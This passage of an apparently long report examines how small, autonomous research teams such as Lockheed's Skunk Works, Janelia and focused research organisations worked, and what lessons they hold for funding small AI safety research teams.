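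The team finished the plane in 143 days, according to *Managing Lockheed’s Skunk Works*, a history on the blog FreakTakes. Lockheed Martin's *The Skunk Works® Legacy* gives the same figure but says this was only seven days early, so the two accounts differ on the deadline. Lockheed didn't receive the formal contract until 16 October. If the 143 days began on 8 June, when Johnson says the clock started, the contract arrived 13 days before the plane was ready. The XP-80 first flew on 8 January 1944, 214 days after 8 June.

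Johnson later wrote down 14 rules. The manager should have almost complete control of a project and report to a division president or higher. The team should have 10 to 25% of the usual number of people, according to FoAM's *The 14 Rules of Skunk Works (aka. "Kelly's Rules")*. The customer's project office should be small too, and Johnson wanted as few written reports as possible. The last rule, which Michigan Tech reproduces, is that pay shouldn't depend on how many people someone supervises, and Johnson said he gave raises to whoever supervised least.

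The U-2 spy plane is the best-known success. Johnson started with 24 other engineers in late 1954, and the total staff grew to 81. In February 1955 a CIA official posted a cheque for $1.25 million to Johnson's home because Lockheed needed cash before the contract was signed, according to the National Security Archive (2013). The first plane was ready in late July, about eight months after the government approved the project. Lockheed returned $2 million of the roughly $22 million budget and built six extra planes from unused spare parts. This reduced the cost per plane from $1.1 million to about $770,000, excluding the engines, which the Air Force supplied.

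Some of this speed came from long hours, as the engineers' work week soon rose from 45 hours to 65. Their team was also about ten times the size of what this report calls a small team. Johnson kept teams small relative to the job, so the Skunk Works is better evidence for giving one manager authority than for having fewer than eight people.

### Where the method failed

One of Johnson's own ideas, a spy plane that would burn liquid hydrogen, became an expensive failure. He had sold it to the Air Force in a secret project called Suntan, but he turned against it, apparently within six months (NASA, 2023). Johnson thought the plane could reach targets only about 2,000 kilometres away, while the Air Force required at least 2,800. Adding fuel would extend the range by only about 3%.

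The four officers who managed Suntan disagreed and kept it going until February 1959, nearly three years after the first engine contract. Estimates of its cost range from $100 million to $250 million. Johnson blamed its end on the short range and the difficulty of supplying hydrogen, but others blamed the budget or the political risk of flying over the Soviet Union. The hydrogen plants later served the space programme. The Air Force had given Suntan the small, determined project office that Johnson's rules require, and that office defended the project long after Johnson, its inventor, had given up on it.

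Lockheed also had trouble repeating the method. Before the company developed the Cheyenne helicopter for the US Army, Johnson let its manager and six supervisors shadow the Skunk Works for six months. Within another six months, their purchasing department was larger than his whole engineering department. The Army had 145 people on the programme when the contract was cancelled, while the CIA and Air Force together had no more than six on the U-2 and its successor, the SR-71.

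A simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose a decision needs everyone's agreement, and each person agrees on the same day 95% of the time. With six people, the chance of a decision that day is

0.95^6 ≈ 74%

With 145 people it is 0.06%. Nobody needed all 145 signatures for every change, but even 20 would reduce the chance to 36%.

A project to build a stealth ship for the Navy had the same problem. Ben Rich, who succeeded Johnson, sent six people to help Lockheed's ocean division, which added 85 of its own. The Navy added another 50 to supervise. One officer asked where the paint locker was, because every Navy ship has one.

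Johnson transferred his method successfully at least once. Lockheed's missile division was struggling with the Agena-D, a space vehicle that worked only 13.6% of the time despite 1,206 people in quality control. Johnson put one engineer in charge, cut quality control to 69 people and returned responsibility for a troublesome sensor to its manufacturer. He estimated that these changes cut the work from 18 months to nine and saved at least $50 million.

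Most of these stories come from Johnson's and Rich's memoirs, and both men had good reason to blame bureaucrats. But the method kept working after Johnson retired, when the Skunk Works built the F-117 stealth aircraft using an idea that he called "theoretical claptrap".

### Institutes made of small groups

Some research institutes try to keep small groups going for decades. The Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge gets block funding from the UK's Medical Research Council. The Independent describes its teams as having three to five researchers under a group leader. The groups share equipment. Managers give priority to purchases that several groups want, which encourages people to work together, according to IfM's *Study explores the strategy behind one of the world's most successful labs*.

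The laboratory has 15 Nobel laureates by its former director's count, but it isn't known for quick projects. In FEBS Network's *The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB)*, the director traces a 2017 prize for cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging molecules, to work in the 1970s. Once the method worked, it saved other people a great deal of time. One team had spent years finding the structure of the bacterial ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. A researcher later found the structure of the mammalian ribosome with one day of data collection and a few weeks of computing.

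The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research charity, tried to reproduce such conditions at its Janelia campus in Virginia, which opened in 2006. Janelia says it copied features of the world's most innovative research institutions, including small groups, internal funding and leaders who still do experiments themselves. In 2019, 190 people worked for 41 group leaders, an average of between four and five per leader. A new leader got a five-year term and money for two staff, and did not have to teach or apply for grants.

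Janelia's group leaders each got about $1 million a year for research, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Janelia Experiment*. A Janelia leaflet lists an annual budget of $130 million and about 600 employees for the whole campus, or $2.9 million and 13 employees for each of its roughly 45 groups. Each group therefore has more people supporting it than working in it. By comparison, the three-person safety team in the earlier grant example would spend $420,000 a year.

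Janelia's tools have spread widely. By 2019 it had sent fluorescent dyes to more than 900 laboratories, and other researchers had cited the papers on its best-known sensors of brain activity over 3,600 times. But Rubin and O'Shea, in *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia*, also describe several problems:

- Small labs often couldn't turn a promising tool into something that outsiders could use, so Janelia added larger project teams with different staff and managers.
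- Janelia generally couldn't change how people liked to work after they arrived, so it had to recruit people who already wanted to work its way.
- Without pressure from managers, the campus slowly drifted towards protecting successful programmes and individual reputations, and away from taking risks.

To resist that drift, Janelia now plans to end each research area after 15 years, even if the work is still going well. McMurray (2026) reports that Janelia is shutting two programmes and phasing out research on rodents. The affected group leaders have about three years to leave and will get an extra $1 million each.

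Rubin and O'Shea both helped lead Janelia, the institution they are judging. They are confident it did work that nobody else would have done in the same time. But the charity could instead have funded about 60 more scientists at universities, and Rubin and O'Shea admit it will be hard to compare Janelia's results with what those scientists might have done.

### Focused research organisations

A focused research organisation (FRO) is a non-profit set up for a fixed number of years to reach one defined technical goal. Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques published the original plan in 2020. *Focused Research Organizations* (Wu, 2023) explains the gap they wanted to fill. Universities don't reward large teams whose work may produce few papers, and companies don't want to pay for tools that everyone can use for free.

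Each FRO has a chief executive and full-time staff, so it looks more like a start-up than a university group. Marblestone now runs Convergent Research, a non-profit that creates FROs. It has launched ten, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Team Science needs Teamwork*.

There is little evidence of what FROs have achieved. AllMind's *NSF Wants To Supercharge FROs*, a summary of an interview with the founders, mentions advances in brain mapping and a 27-fold improvement in the cost-performance of protein measurement. These are the founders' claims about their own programme, and a better measurement tool doesn't prove that a university or company would have been slower. The University of Glasgow's *Focused Research Organisations* (2025) announced a study of whether FROs could help British science, but the study's partner is Convergent's UK branch, so it won't be fully independent.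 Nobody seems to have published an independent evaluation of an FRO that has finished its term.

Britain is now helping to set up FROs as well as studying them. In April, Convergent Research (2026) announced two new ones with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which the UK government funds. Meridial will map connections in living brains, and Echo Labs will build tools for understanding ecosystems. Both came out of a residency for people who want to found an FRO. It is far too early to judge either FRO.

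The American version is much larger. In December 2025, the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced its Tech Labs programme to fund independent teams working on technical bottlenecks. It planned to choose the first teams by mid-2026, according to the American Institute of Physics. According to *NSF Tech Labs Will Fund Research Teams Up to $50 Million* (Almeida, 2026), each award is $10 million to $50 million a year for at least four years, with payments tied to milestones. In early April the NSF was still preparing to launch the programme, leaving less than three months to choose teams on the original timetable.

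Even the smallest Tech Labs award would pay for about 24 three-person safety teams at the rate in the grant example. One team of three couldn't sensibly spend that much, and splitting the money among 24 independent teams would remove the single goal that justifies the award.

### Does safety research have goals like these?

Some safety research has a clear target. Anthropic's project to build a method for finding jailbreaks had one, along with a deadline. A focused research organization (FRO) could similarly build interpretability tools for every major open-weight model, or maintain hidden tests that AI developers can't train on, and an outsider could check whether it had succeeded.

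Paying by milestone suits exploratory work less well. Nobody could have named emergent misalignment as a goal in 2024, so a funder using milestones would have rewarded Betley's team for something else.

A goal can also stop looking worthwhile before the organisation reaches it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering of neural networks in 2025, and Anthropic's team made a similar change in 2026. A five-year FRO founded in 2022 to reverse-engineer neural networks completely might have had to decide in its fourth year whether to drop the goal its staff had joined for and its funder had paid for.

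In an interview with the Federation of American Scientists, Rodriques distinguishes FROs from more exploratory independent labs. A proposal for American "X-Labs" included exploratory work, with seven years of flexible funding instead of payments for milestones. This model would suit a safety team better, though the proposed budgets also started at $10 million a year.

Janelia's project teams suggest a way to combine the two kinds of work. A small group can explore until it has a tool that works once, and a larger team with a fixed goal can then make it reliable. Activation oracles followed roughly this path, from a MATS project to tools that Anthropic used on its own models, although nobody set up a new organisation for it.

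### New safety organisations

Catalyze is an incubator that helps people start AI safety organisations. It designed a three-month pilot for up to 20 participants, who would spend two of those months in London. The programme would match technical researchers with people who had experience of running things, then introduce them to advisers and donors.

Catalyze originally planned to run the pilot in early 2024. Its winter 2024–25 programme produced 11 organisations, several of which were soon looking for between $50,000 and $1.5 million. They included groups working on hardware security and legal reform as well as technical research. Longterm Wiki's March 2026 copy of Catalyze's website gives a total of about 15.

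These totals count launches, so they include any organisation that has since closed or never produced research that others used. Many new safety organisations become inactive. A donor could learn a lot by checking, two years after the programme ended, which of the 11 still have staff, what each has published and who has used that work. This would take perhaps a day or two.

Fellowships also create organisations, though usually as a by-product. Marius Hobbhahn and Jesse Hoogland both went through MATS before starting Apollo Research and Timaeus, respectively. Both organisations succeeded and are now too large to count as small teams, because Apollo grew and Timaeus became part of Resolution. They are also two of the best-known cases from a programme with more than 500 fellows, so they are weak evidence of a typical fellow's chances.

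A frontier lab can set up a protected team faster than any incubator because it already has the staff and computers, but it can end the protection just as fast. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It gave the team four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke it up ten months after announcing it. The team had published research, including work on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, but Leike said it had struggled to get computing power.

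The Skunk Works also depended on the trust of a few executives. Johnson kept his independence partly because he was famous and had turned down the job of running Lockheed. Rich had less protection, and the company and the Air Force began to supervise him more closely, even while the F-117 program was going well.

### What can be copied

The conditions seem to divide roughly into those money can buy, such as model access, computing power and deadlines, and those it can't, such as taste, trust and the slack to follow up an unexpected result.

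| Condition | Can money buy it? | How long does it take? | What usually goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Yes | Minutes for an API, days for an open-weight model | The provider withdraws the model or service |
| Computing power | Yes | Hours to days if rented | Large training runs use up the budget |
| AI agents | Yes | Minutes | The team runs more experiments than it can check |
| Flexible money | Yes, from the right funder | About 13 weeks for a private grant | Renewal comes too late, or milestones return |
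| Fixed end date | It costs nothing | A day | The team chooses safe questions |
| Early informal publication | It costs almost nothing | Hours to days | Mistakes spread before anyone checks |
| Few people | It costs nothing | Immediate in a new team | Partners and funders add staff of their own |
| Freedom from launches and company review | Partly, by paying for independence | As long as it takes to get money | Help from a lab brings its review back |
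| Authority for the lead | No, someone senior has to grant it | A day to grant, often years to earn | The organisation takes it back |
| Research taste | Only by hiring someone who has it | Years to develop | The funder mistakes confidence or one success for taste |
| Trust among collaborators | No | Months or years of shared work | The founders have hardly worked together |
| Slack for accidental findings | The time, yes | A few weeks per project | Planned work fills it |

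Authority doesn't fit this division well. The Army could pay for the Cheyenne and Johnson could train the project's managers, but neither gave one person the final say over both the company's staff and the Army's. A chief executive could have granted part of that authority in an afternoon, for free. Founders of an independent team have such authority from the start and only need to avoid signing it away to a funder or host organisation.

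Slack is easier to buy than it looks. In the grant example, an extra month of salaries for three people costs $26,000. The stealth aircraft began when a Skunk Works mathematician read a dense, nine-year-old Russian paper on radar, and emergent misalignment began when Betley had time to retry a failed experiment. Funders can pay for that time, but they can't make anyone notice what they have found. Janelia's drift towards safer work suggests that someone has to keep protecting that time after the first success.

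Taste and trust are hard to buy. Janelia had generous funding and still had to select people who already liked working its way. Johnson could start quickly because he knew which engineers he wanted, and he fixed the Agena's sensor problem partly by phoning a manufacturer he had worked with before. Three of the eight people who wrote the subliminal learning paper had already worked together on emergent misalignment. A funder in a hurry would therefore do better to back people who have finished a project together than to introduce strangers and give them a deadline.
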